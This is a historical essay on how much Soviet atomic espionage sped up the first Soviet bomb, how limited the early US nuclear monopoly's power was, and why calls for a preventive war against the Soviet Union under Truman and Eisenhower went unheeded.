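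The Soviet designers' own work appeared in 1951. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, an improved bomb that year weighed half as much as the Nagasaki bomb and was twice as powerful, with a core of both uranium-235 and plutonium. Gordin's article dates one of the 1951 tests to 24 September and gives its yield as 38 kilotons.

### Why a stolen design might save no time

A country can test a plutonium bomb only when it has both a working design and enough plutonium. Two teams can work on these at the same time, so the date of the test depends on whichever team finishes last. Suppose that the design is ready in month D and the plutonium in month P. Ignoring the time needed for assembly, the test comes in month max(D, P), which is the later of the two. If D₀ and P₀ are the months without the theft, and D₁ and P₁ the months with it, then:

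time saved = max(D₀, P₀) − max(D₁, P₁)

In this illustration, month 0 is August 1945. With the stolen papers, the design is ready in month 40 and the plutonium in month 48, so the test takes place in month 48, as it really did in August 1949. The other numbers are invented. The table shows four ways things might have gone without the theft.

| Without the theft | Design ready | Plutonium ready | Test | Time saved by the theft |
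|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designers do almost as well alone | Month 46 | Month 48 | Month 48 | None |
| The design takes much longer | Month 66 | Month 48 | Month 66 | 18 months |
| The plutonium takes longer | Month 46 | Month 60 | Month 60 | 12 months |
| Both take longer | Month 66 | Month 60 | Month 66 | 18 months |

In the top row, the spies spare the designers six months of work, but the designers then wait longer for plutonium and the test date doesn't change. So a stolen design brings the test forward only if the design would otherwise have been finished after the plutonium was ready, or if the theft also speeds up plutonium production. The bottom row shows that the time saved on each part can't simply be added together. The theft saves 26 months on the design and 12 on the plutonium, but the test comes only 18 months sooner.

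This partly explains why the estimates differ. Dean and the congressional committee looked at how much the spies had given away, which indicates how much work they saved but can exaggerate how much sooner the bomb came. Gordin thinks the uranium shortage and the state of Soviet heavy industry slowed the bomb most, which would make a stolen design matter less. Holloway's dates make sense if, without espionage, Soviet designers would have finished well after the plutonium was ready, or if the plutonium too would have come later.

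### Which would have been slower?

Once the Soviets had the stolen design, producing the plutonium almost certainly took longer than preparing the rest of the bomb. They tested the bomb within a month of finishing the core, which suggests that the other parts were more or less ready by then.

Espionage probably helped Soviet plutonium production somewhat. By July 1943 Kurchatov had read 237 intelligence reports from the United States, including 29 on reactors that used uranium and graphite and 14 on plutonium and neptunium, which decays into plutonium. These reports may have saved him from choosing the wrong kind of reactor, but they could not supply uranium, and they did not prevent the breakdowns of 1948. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted that Fuchs knew more about uranium-235 than about plutonium. It suspected Pontecorvo partly because somebody else would have had to provide the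 plutonium information that Fuchs lacked. Espionage seems more likely to have saved months than years in plutonium production.

It is harder to say how long the design would have taken without the spies. As a rough comparison, Los Alamos started in March 1943 and tested an implosion bomb 28 months later. If the laboratory at Sarov had worked at the same pace from the spring of 1947, it would have finished in the summer of 1949, just as the plutonium became available. On that assumption, the stolen design saved almost no time.

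But there are good reasons to think Sarov would have been slower. Holloway says that Soviet scientists learned from Fuchs about the spontaneous fission that rules out a gun-type plutonium bomb. This was new to them because they had no plutonium to study. Without Fuchs or Hall, they might have worked on a plutonium gun until their own reactor produced enough of the metal for them to discover the mistake, and only then turned to implosion. The Smyth Report would not have helped, since it left implosion out. Even with the American design, Sarov needed most of the time until 1949 to build a bomb. The design would therefore probably have been the slower part, perhaps by a year or more.

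The improved bomb of 1951 shows when Soviet designers had a bomb of their own to test. The timing fits Holloway's dates but does not prove them. The designers had put the copy first, so they might have finished their own bomb sooner if they had worked on nothing else. But they also learned a lot from building the copy, and without it their own bomb might have taken longer. A core that contained uranium-235 also had to wait for the separation plants, even if the design was ready earlier.

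Those plants also limit how long the delay could have been. The first Soviet diffusion plant could enrich uranium only to 75 per cent uranium-235, but a bomb needed over 90. Beria gave its engineers three months to fix the problem and told them to prepare for prison if they failed. They completed the enrichment by passing the uranium through a separator with a 6,000-ton magnet at another plant. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and its first bomb would have been a gun-type weapon if the uranium had been available earlier.

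So even if the designers at Sarov had failed to make implosion work, they could probably have built a uranium gun bomb some time after 1951, once the plants had made enough material. Fuchs had helped with diffusion too, so without him the uranium might have come later. But Shamberg says that Soviet scientists chose diffusion as their main method because of the Smyth Report, which anyone could buy.

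### Checking the stolen design

According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn* questions whether the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists checked, rechecked and adapted the stolen data, and Gordin thinks this may have taken as much time as the theft saved.

Khariton and Smirnov recall that Soviet scientists needed a great deal of experiment and calculation to confirm the American design. Secrecy slowed this work, because most of Kurchatov's colleagues did not know about the spies, and many thought another Soviet group was working on the same problem. Kurchatov gained a reputation for scientific intuition, but Holloway says his insights often came from reading the intelligence.

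*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. This seems right, and the two-branch example gives another reply. Suppose the stolen papers could have given Sarov a finished design by month 30, and checking them took another ten months. The design would be ready in month 40, still eight months before the plutonium, so the checking would have taken a lot of work without delaying the test. Gordin's argument is strongest if the designers would have finished on time without help, because then the theft saved no time whether or not they checked the papers.

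Gordin also grants that the Soviets "surely saved much uncertainty", which may have mattered more to Stalin than the time. An average delay can hide a small risk of a very long one. Suppose that without the spies there was a nine in ten chance of a ten-month delay and a one in ten chance of a five-year delay. The most likely delay is then ten months, but the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 months. If Gordin is right and the likely delay was zero, the average is still six months because of the one in ten chance of a five-year delay.

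A failed first test is the most obvious way the unlucky case could have happened. Plutonium for another bomb was ready about two months after the test, so a shortage of material would not have delayed a second attempt for long. But someone would have had to find the fault, and the people best able to find it might have been in prison or dead. Veterans of the project told Khariton and Smirnov that Beria had a list of who would be shot or jailed if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position. Copying a bomb that had already worked twice made such a failure much less likely.

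### A working range

Without espionage, the first Soviet test would most likely have come one to two years later, between August 1950 and August 1951. The lower half of this range fits a bomb design that was ready about a year after the plutonium. The upper half allows for more trouble with implosion, or for a later start to plutonium production. In 1946 the CIA's predecessor, which had not allowed for spies, made a similar forecast, expecting a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953.

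Espionage could have saved the Soviet Union almost no time if its designers would have matched the pace of Los Alamos without it, or three years if they would have taken more than twice as long. A delay of more than three years was unlikely even without espionage, because uranium-235 offered another way to a bomb, but espionage made it less likely still. Nobody has good evidence of how large the risk of such a delay was, so it is better to keep it separate than to include it in the estimate of one to two years.

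## How much power did the monopoly give the United States?

If espionage ended the nuclear monopoly one to two years early, the harm to the United States depends on how much power the monopoly gave it. Until 1948 the monopoly was of little use on the battlefield, because the United States had few bombs, few aircraft that could carry them, and too few troops to hold Western Europe while the bombing took effect. Stalin still feared the bomb. That fear probably made him more careful about using force, but it did not make him more willing to compromise.

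### Few bombs and fewer bombers

The official counts in the table come from the Department of Energy (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher counts, and the proportional gap is largest in the early years. Histories that rely on similar estimates can make the early arsenal look much stronger than it was. For example, Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994) puts the US arsenal at about 100 bombs at the end of 1948, twice the official figure.

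| Year | Bombs, official count | Total yield, megatons | Bombs, rival series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 640 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 1,005 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 1,436 |

A megaton is 1,000 kilotons. The bombs of 1948 averaged 25 kilotons each, not much more than the first Soviet bomb.

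The bombs were not ready to drop, either. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter by the political scientist Paul Avey, reports that in 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one, and that in the middle of that year all the crews together could prepare only two a day. At that rate, fifty bombs would have taken 25 days. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept the bombs, and Truman would not hand them to the military in peacetime. He also kept their number so secret that military planners had to guess it. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a 1947 war plan called Broiler, whose planners assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, although the United States had only thirteen at the time.

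Until mid-1948, the only aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb was a modified B-29, a wartime bomber. Avey counts 30 to 35 of them, all in one unit at Roswell, New Mexico, while Battle counts 22 in 1947. The bombers could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States, so in a war they would have had to fly from Britain, Egypt or Okinawa. Planners rated the longer British runways "inadequate for the B-29", and Air Force leaders privately accepted that crews would have to fly one-way missions to hit some of Broiler's targets. The B-36, which could reach the Soviet Union from American bases, began to enter service in June 1948, but only in small numbers.

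Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for these bombers, was in poor condition. The Army Air Forces set it up in March 1946, but the decision to build a strong atomic striking force came only at the end of 1947, and tight budgets then slowed the work (Moody, *Building a Strategic Air Force*, 1995). By 1947 the command had half the people it was supposed to have. When General Curtis LeMay took over in October 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit the target. Over 303 bomb runs, the circular error (the distance within which half the bombs would land) was 10,100 feet, or nearly two miles. A Hiroshima-sized bomb landing that far away would have left the target standing.

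### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. They assigned the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. In May 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assessed the first month of the current war plan, Trojan, in which bombers would attack seventy Soviet cities. By Battle's count, the plan called for 147 atomic bombs.

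The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. Fuel production would be hit hardest, since the bombs would probably wreck every refinery that made high-grade aviation petrol. But the attack would not make the Soviet government surrender. It would confirm Soviet propaganda about foreign powers for most of the population and strengthen their will to fight.

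The committee also thought that an atomic attack would not stop Soviet forces from advancing quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. They would weaken only later, as fuel and equipment ran short. This was the most damaging finding, because the West had almost nothing else to stop them with. It might have punished the Soviet Union for taking Western Europe, but it could not have prevented the invasion. In March 1949 British officials estimated that the Western powers could muster about ten divisions. Avey puts Soviet strength at 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and at least another 135 at home.

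These results were also optimistic, because the committee had orders to leave aside whether the bombers would get through. It assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target area, with a circular error, as the original typescript of Harmon and colleagues shows, of 3,000 feet. LeMay's crews had just missed by more than three times that. If bombs scatter around the aiming point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share that lands within a distance *r* is:

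share = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

where *c* is the circular error. With an error of 3,000 feet, half the bombs land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. With an error of 10,100 feet, only about 6 per cent do. LeMay's crews improved with training, so this is a picture of the force he inherited rather than of the one that would have fought in 1950.

Many bombers might not have reached their targets. In early 1949, the head of the Navy questioned an Air Force study of the attack, and the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee sided with the Navy (Condit, 1996, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949*). The committee said information on Soviet air defences was so thin that the Air Force might well have underestimated them. A later technical review, which Battle summarises, estimated that Strategic Air Command would lose half its bombers in a daylight raid or a third at night. Harmon's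 committee had calculated that if only half the bombs reached their targets, about 1.5 million people would die and the damage would fall by half.

Harmon's committee also noted that planners had set aside some bombs for Soviet atomic installations but did not know enough to assign them targets. It doubted that the attack on the seventy cities would destroy much of the Soviet atomic programme by chance. So a few months before the first Soviet test, the United States could have killed millions of people and probably still left the Soviet bomb project largely intact.

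The committee still called atomic attack the only way to do serious damage to Soviet war-making quickly. It thought the advantages of using the bomb early would be "transcending", and wanted the armed forces to be able to deliver as many bombs as possible. Planners followed this advice. Their next plan, Offtackle, aimed 220 bombs at 104 cities. According to Holloway, it also assumed that bombing would not stop the Soviet advance. Under the plan, the Western Allies would lose continental Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in the Second World War. Holloway writes that the Joint Chiefs approved the plan in December 1949, after the monopoly had ended.

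### What Stalin thought of the bomb

Stalin may have known how weak the American force was. Avey quotes the historian Vojtech Mastny, who thinks that Soviet intelligence gave a fairly accurate picture of American strength, including the number of bombs. If Mastny is right, Stalin had a better idea of the stockpile than some American war planners did.

In public, Stalin dismissed the bomb. He told an interviewer in September 1946 that atomic bombs were "meant to frighten those with weak nerves" and could not decide a war. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had said in a November 1945 speech that no country could keep a technical secret to itself for long, and that the Soviet Union would have atomic energy too (discussed in Resis, 1988, *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War, 1945-1946*).

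Stalin's spending on a crash programme in a country ruined by war suggests that he did not believe his own public dismissal of the bomb. In private he told his scientists that Hiroshima had broken the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". In 1950 he worried that even a few bombs could destroy Moscow. Avey argues that Stalin showed contempt for the bomb in public to discourage the United States from making threats. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that he thought the bomb unimportant.

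But Stalin does not seem to have expected a sudden American attack. In 1949 he said the United States was less ready to attack than the Soviet Union was to repel it, and the Harmon Report would have supported him. He was more afraid of stumbling into a war in which the Americans would use the bomb, and of giving in to American pressure backed by it.

After the Soviet test, Stalin said that if the bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have "tested" one on the Soviet Union. Espionage probably saved about that much time. The remark suggests that he thought the extra time was valuable, but it is not evidence that Truman planned an attack. Stalin had just succeeded at something enormously expensive, so he had reason to exaggerate the danger it had removed.

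Stalin answered American pressure with what he called "tenacity and steadfastness". When the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London in September 1945, the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, reportedly joked to Molotov that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviet side kept stalling. Molotov deliberately took a hard line to show that the bomb did not frighten him. The Americans had hoped the monopoly would make Soviet diplomats more flexible, but Holloway thinks it made them less flexible, because Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more demands.

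### The Berlin blockade

The main test of the monopoly came in Berlin, which the four victorious powers occupied jointly but which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. On 1 June 1948 the United States, Britain and France agreed to create a West German state, and later that month they announced a new currency for their zones. Stalin saw a revived Germany on the American side as a serious threat. The Soviet Union closed the roads to Berlin on 19 June and the railways and waterways on 24 June. Stalin hoped to make the Western powers drop the new state or, failing that, leave the city.

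Avey asks why Stalin did not wait before confronting the United States. The Soviet bomb was only about a year away, and with it he could have challenged the United States at less risk. Avey argues that the West German state would have been formed before the bomb was ready. So the monopoly did not deter Stalin from starting the confrontation when he thought the stakes were high enough.

Once the blockade began, though, Stalin held back a great deal. The United States and Britain supplied their sectors by air, and Soviet forces could have stopped them by sending up fighters or jamming the radars that guided the aircraft. Instead, Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air routes at a joint control centre, and they let food and coal reach the western sectors from the Soviet zone. In October 1948 American intelligence officers reported that this trade still met most of the sectors' needs.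 The historian William Stivers, whom Avey cites, thinks the airlift would have failed if Moscow had sealed the city completely, and the Americans would then have had to leave or use force.

Stalin also made no preparations for a wider war. Once the airlift was clearly working, he accepted defeat and lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for a meeting of foreign ministers. At that meeting the Soviet side acknowledged a duty to keep the routes to Berlin open, which gave the Western powers a firmer claim to access than they had before the crisis. The Western powers also went ahead with creating the West German state.

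The most open American nuclear threat in the Berlin crisis was a bluff. On 15 July 1948 the United States announced that it was sending sixty B-29s to Britain. The planes could drop ordinary bombs, but none could carry atomic bombs, and no atomic bombs went with them. If the United States had sent atomic bombers instead, their weapons would have had to cross the Atlantic in pieces on cargo aircraft, many of which were busy supplying Berlin.

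The Soviet Union hardly reacted to the B-29s. Avey thinks Soviet leaders probably knew that the aircraft were not atomic bombers, and in any case had long assumed that the United States would use the bomb in a war. They had approved new air defences, mainly for Moscow, on 30 June, before the aircraft arrived. Fear of the bomb may have influenced Stalin over Berlin, but this deployment did not add to it.

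That fear is hard to prove. Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American atomic response in their decisions on Berlin. He infers that they did from their general views of the bomb and from their caution. Some of that caution had other causes. The Soviet authorities let trade continue partly because it helped their own zone's economy and partly because they could not seal the city off completely. Stalin also had reason to avoid a war with a much richer country, whether or not it had the bomb.

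### Restraint without concessions

Avey finds the same caution elsewhere. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, and when Truman refused, the Soviet military banned its ships and aircraft from approaching the northern island of Hokkaido. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline in 1946 but left within about two months. Later that year Stalin demanded a share in controlling the Turkish Straits, then dropped the demand. These cases don't isolate the effect of the bomb, but Stalin repeatedly backed away when pressing on would have meant fighting the United States.

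It is hard to find anything Stalin gave up because the Americans had the bomb. He kept control of Eastern Europe, rejected the Baruch Plan, and blockaded Berlin. Njolstad writes that the Berlin crisis showed American defence chiefs how unprepared they were to use their monopoly for military or political ends. Truman did not approve a basic policy on atomic war until September 1948, three years after Hiroshima. It required the armed forces to be ready to use the bomb but left the decision to him.

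*Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), by the political scientist George Quester, examines why the United States did not exploit its advantage. The state of the bomber force explains much of this up to 1948, but less in 1949, when the United States had 170 bombs and could have done terrible damage even if many of the bombers had failed. Truman still made no explicit atomic threat against the Soviet Union. He had told his advisers that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again, but that he would if he had to.

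The two positions are compatible if the monopoly was better at discouraging attack than at winning concessions. Stalin could believe that Truman would use the bomb in a major war without believing that he would use it over the government of Poland. Holloway similarly argues that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force and less willing to compromise. He also thinks it gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. This effect on American rather than Soviet policy may have been the monopoly's most useful one.

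The monopoly ended just as US atomic strength was growing. Without espionage it would probably have lasted another year or two, during which the United States had 299 bombs and then 438, compared with 13 in 1947. The spies therefore deprived the United States of a much stronger monopoly than the one it had held for most of the period. That stronger monopoly would have mattered most to those who wanted a preventive war. Even then, the ability to deliver the bombs would have lagged behind the stockpile. In February 1950, reviewers of the Offtackle war plan found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the flights it required.

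After August 1949, the Americans could still do far more damage than they would suffer. But they and the allies whose airfields they needed could no longer be sure of escaping damage.

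## Who urged preventive war, and why did it not happen?

A small minority of American officers, officials and writers, and a few people in Britain, wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it grew too strong. The most senior officials among them spoke up after the monopoly had ended in August 1949. Truman never came close to agreeing, and another year or two of monopoly would probably not have changed his mind.

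### The logic of fighting now

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of such attacks for the US Air Force, distinguishes this from pre-emption, in which a state strikes first because it believes its enemy is about to attack.

A leader who reasons this way compares the cost of war now with the expected cost of waiting. War now looks better if:

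C₀ < p × C₁ + (1 − p) × B

Here C₀ is the loss from war now, C₁ is the loss from war after the enemy has caught up, and p is the probability of that later war if the leader waits. B is the loss from staying at peace with a stronger enemy, such as having to give way in disputes. The losses include everything the leader cares about, such as allies and conscience as well as casualties.

If B is small, the condition becomes p > C₀/C₁. If the later war would be four times as bad, a leader should attack once its probability exceeds 25 per cent. For someone who thinks war is certain, believing that it will be worse later is enough to justify attacking now. This is why advocates of preventive war insisted that nobody could reason with Moscow.

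Even a leader who accepts this argument may prefer to attack next year. Waiting brings another year of peace, more bombs, and some chance that the enemy will change course. The risk is that the window of advantage, the limited time in which a state can use its lead, will close first. Let h be the chance that it closes within a year, G the gain from waiting that year, and L the loss from missing the chance altogether, which is the right side of the first inequality minus the left. The leader should attack at once if:

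h × L > G

Suppose that C₀ is 100, C₁ is 400, p is a half, B is zero and G is 30. Waiting then has an expected cost of 200, so L is 100. A leader who expects the lead to last about five years might put h at 0.2. The risk of waiting is then worth 20, which is less than G, so the leader should wait. If the lead is expected to last only two years, h is about 0.5 and the risk is worth 50, which is more than G, so the leader should attack now. These numbers are invented, but they show how a shorter lead can make war more tempting.

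The pressure to start a preventive war depends on how long the leading country expects its lead to last. The atomic spies shortened the American lead in secret, and American intelligence kept expecting the Soviet bomb to come later than it did. The theft therefore put less pressure on Truman to act than it would have if he had known its full extent in 1946.

### Calls for war before August 1949

General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was among the earliest advocates of preventive war. According to RAND, he told the New York Times in September 1945 that the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan. That plan dates from 1946, so if RAND's report is right, he must have meant international control in general. In January 1946 he wrote that unless the world adopted an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons, the United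 States and its allies "must have an exclusive supremacy in the field".

Air force generals made similar-sounding statements, but some of these statements were closer to pre-emption. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, said in early 1946 that the only defence against an atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". That could mean destroying bombers as they prepare to take off, or destroying a bomb factory years before it produces anything. The generals rarely said which they meant. They also stood to gain from the argument, since striking first would need a large air force.

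The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific came closer than any other official body to endorsing preventive war. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the board, which included several generals and admirals. In December 1947 it reported that the country should revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that the armed forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

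The Joint Chiefs put brackets around these passages before sending the report to the White House, because they thought such a change was for the president to decide. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, added a letter about possible legislation that would make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Retaliation normally means responding to an attack that has already happened, and Gentile thinks Forrestal was hedging. The proposal never became policy.

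Gentile also finds preventive thinking in the war plans of the period, but the plans are weaker evidence because they described how to bomb the Soviet Union quickly once a war had begun. Gentile himself reports that military studies of the time predicted that the Soviets would avoid a major war for several years, and that any such war would result from Moscow misjudging the risks.

Major General Orvil Anderson, who took over the Air War College in 1947, was more explicit. He had already written in an official survey of the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy another country. On that view, destroying the force first would count as defence. In June 1948 a paper by students at the college concluded that attacking before the Soviet Union had weapons of mass destruction "appears to be the only ultimate means" of making the United States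 secure.

Outside the armed forces, most advocates wanted to begin with a threat. RAND includes in this group James Burnham, a philosopher at New York University who published *The Struggle for the World* in 1947. These advocates wanted the United States to use its monopoly to make Moscow behave less aggressively and accept international control of atomic energy. They thought that if this led to war, it was better to fight before the Soviets had the bomb.

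RAND ranks Winston Churchill among the most hawkish advocates, though in 1948 he proposed an ultimatum rather than an immediate attack. That April, the American ambassador in London reported Churchill's view that the West should tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have their cities razed. Churchill was then leader of the opposition, so he had no power to issue the ultimatum, and the bombs belonged to the United States.

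RAND found no evidence for some historians' claim that Forrestal and the leaders of the Air Force urged Truman to start a preventive war during the Berlin blockade. They did press him to say when he would use atomic weapons, but he could answer that question without intending to start a war.

### Did Russell want a war or a threat?

Bertrand Russell's record on preventive war is more complicated than writers suggest when they cite him, as they often do, as the philosopher who wanted to bomb Moscow. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, say he proposed striking the Soviet Union before it grew strong. On 1 September 1945 Russell wrote in a private letter that one thing could save the world, an American war on Russia within two years to set up a world empire, but he added that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

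For the next three years he advocated threatening the Soviet Union with war. He wanted the West to form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join it on terms that included international control of atomic energy, and go to war if it refused. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society, "I am inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce."

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, points out that it matters whether someone who recommends such a threat expects it to work. Until the end of 1947 Russell usually said in public that it would. In March 1948, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, he offered "no opinion" on whether Moscow would give in. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", but he still favoured the threat. Perkins calls this position harsh and perhaps indefensible, and finds it nowhere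 else in Russell's writing.

Russell made his most notorious remarks in November 1948, at Westminster School in London. Answering a question after his talk, he said that if Soviet policy did not change, the possibilities were war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He ruled out submission and thought the choice between the other two was clear. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war, but he denied calling for one. Perkins thinks Russell was only comparing a smaller war with a larger one, since in the talk he had recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that Moscow would see it could not win.

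*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* also concludes that he meant to prevent a war by threatening one. Russell was never an absolute pacifist; he had supported the war against Hitler and thought that appeasement would fail with Stalin as it had in the 1930s. But the article quotes him as saying in October 1945 that if the Soviet Union refused to join a world government, a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find". Albert Einstein, who wanted a world government as much as Russell did, proposed inviting the Soviets and going ahead without them if they refused.

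The philosopher Douglas Lackey objects that an ultimatum is hardly different from a call for war if it tells a state to give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that Russell wanted Moscow to give up only the right to arm and make war, and would have let it keep its system of government. Perkins is right about what Russell said, but Stalin had already refused international control and would probably have agreed with Lackey. If Stalin had refused again, the West would have had to fight or back down in public. Russell acknowledged this in 1959, when he told an interviewer that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". So his policy carried a high risk of war even when he was optimistic about it.

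### Calls for war after August 1949

Talk of preventive war continued inside the US government after the Soviet test. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (International Security, 1988/89), which covers 1949 to 1954, and Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990), which covers 1945 to 1955, both find that people with access to the president took the idea seriously. Much of their evidence dates from after the monopoly ended. Trachtenberg's "wasting asset" is the American atomic lead, which lost value as the Soviet arsenal grew. RAND, which draws on both articles, sees no sign that the Soviet test itself brought a rush of new calls for war. That rush came with the invasion of South Korea in June 1950, which Washington blamed on Moscow.

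On 25 August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, told a crowd at the Boston Navy Yard that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The New York Times speculated that Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, had prompted him to say it, because Johnson was saying much the same in private. Truman rebuked Matthews but let him keep his job.

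About a week later, Anderson told an Alabama newspaper that, if ordered to, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". Time's *Background For War* (1950) reprinted the remark. He also said he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. The Air Force removed him from his command.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the implosion bomb, seems to have been even more impatient. Life magazine's 1957 obituary quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quotation is second-hand, but the obituary also describes him as one of the few scientists who favoured preventive war.

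Officials also raised preventive war in private. In November 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, asked the National Security Council how far the United States would let itself be driven before it attacked the problem "at its heart, namely Moscow". In January 1951 the Joint Chiefs issued a paper that called it "militarily foolhardy" to fight a land war against China while leaving the Soviet Union untouched. That month Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, proposed leaving Korea, attacking China from the air and sea, and bombing the Soviet Union with atomic weapons if it joined in. Truman told him this was "Top Secret malarky".

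Smith and Symington wanted to widen a war already under way, which is not preventive war in the strict sense. But they used the same argument, that the United States should fight its main enemy while it still had the advantage. That argument had some appeal for Truman too, since his diary shows that he considered sending Stalin a nuclear ultimatum during the Korean War.

### What the presidents decided

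The clearest rejection of preventive war under Truman is in *NSC 68*, a policy paper he received in April 1950. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the team that wrote it. *NSC 68* argued against a surprise attack because atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, and Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. It also warned that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a decent international order afterwards. The paper concluded that atomic strength was "not sufficient by itself" to improve the American position against Moscow.

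Truman did not endorse the paper until after the Korean War had begun, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze. He therefore committed himself to its rejection of preventive war when pressure for one was unusually strong. The paper did not rule out pre-emption. Nitze's team wanted American forces to be ready to strike, if possible, "before the Soviet blow is actually delivered".

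Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, gave preventive war more thought. That spring, a committee overseeing a review of his foreign policy suggested giving Moscow two years to come to terms or face the prospect of general war. His advisers turned the proposal down. In August the Soviet Union tested a much more powerful bomb, and the Air Force warned in a study that the American position would soon be "militarily unmanageable".

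On 8 September Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that he feared the cost of staying ready for war indefinitely would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship at home. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether their "duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war" at the best moment they could choose. In the terms of the first inequality, he was worried about B, because he thought a long armed peace might ruin the country even if the Soviets never attacked.

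The subject came up again in December, when Eisenhower met Churchill, who was prime minister again, in Bermuda. Churchill said that if the Russians really meant to destroy the free nations, perhaps the allies should act before Moscow had as many bombs as the United States. Eisenhower answered that, logically, perhaps they ought to consider it. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs briefed him on a paper that suggested "deliberately precipitating war with the USSR in the near future". He was noncommittal. In June, when Dulles worried that the alliances might fall apart, Eisenhower asked the National Security Council, "Should the United States now get ready to fight the Soviet Union?" He added that he had raised the question before and had never meant it as a joke.

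But Eisenhower never ordered anyone to prepare for such a war, and on 6 January 1955 he approved a policy statement that ruled out both preventive war and "acts to provoke war". According to RAND, he almost certainly never regarded preventive war as a reasonable option. This seems right, although an adviser who heard him in June 1954 might have doubted it.

### Why it did not happen

For most of the monopoly, the United States had too few bombs and bombers to win a preventive war quickly. This was a good reason for restraint, but it explains little of what people said at the time. RAND notes that most opponents of preventive war did not know how small the secret stockpile was. Truman himself received no formal briefing on it until April 1947, and the figure shocked him. The generals who favoured attacking were among the few who knew its size. The shortage was over by the middle of 1953, when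 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, but Eisenhower still held back.

The Soviet army was a more lasting obstacle. The Harmon Report had found in 1949 that atomic bombing would not stop it from advancing into Western Europe. After Anderson's removal, Time argued that the Soviets would gain more by taking Western Europe than they could lose to American atomic bombing. An American attack would thus have led to the Soviet conquest that American policy was meant to prevent. More bombs did not solve this problem. In February 1955 Pentagon analysts estimated that an all-out atomic offensive would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc. They still thought it unlikely that the allies could hold Soviet forces in Central Europe for more than a month or two with the atomic weapons then allotted to the task.

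Western Europeans would have lost their own countries in a preventive war, and the United States needed their airfields to fight it. In July 1950, American and British officials discussed whether to attack the Soviet Union if China entered the Korean War. The Americans got no support and dropped the idea. An ally's objection could in practice stop an attack, at least while most American bombers needed overseas bases.

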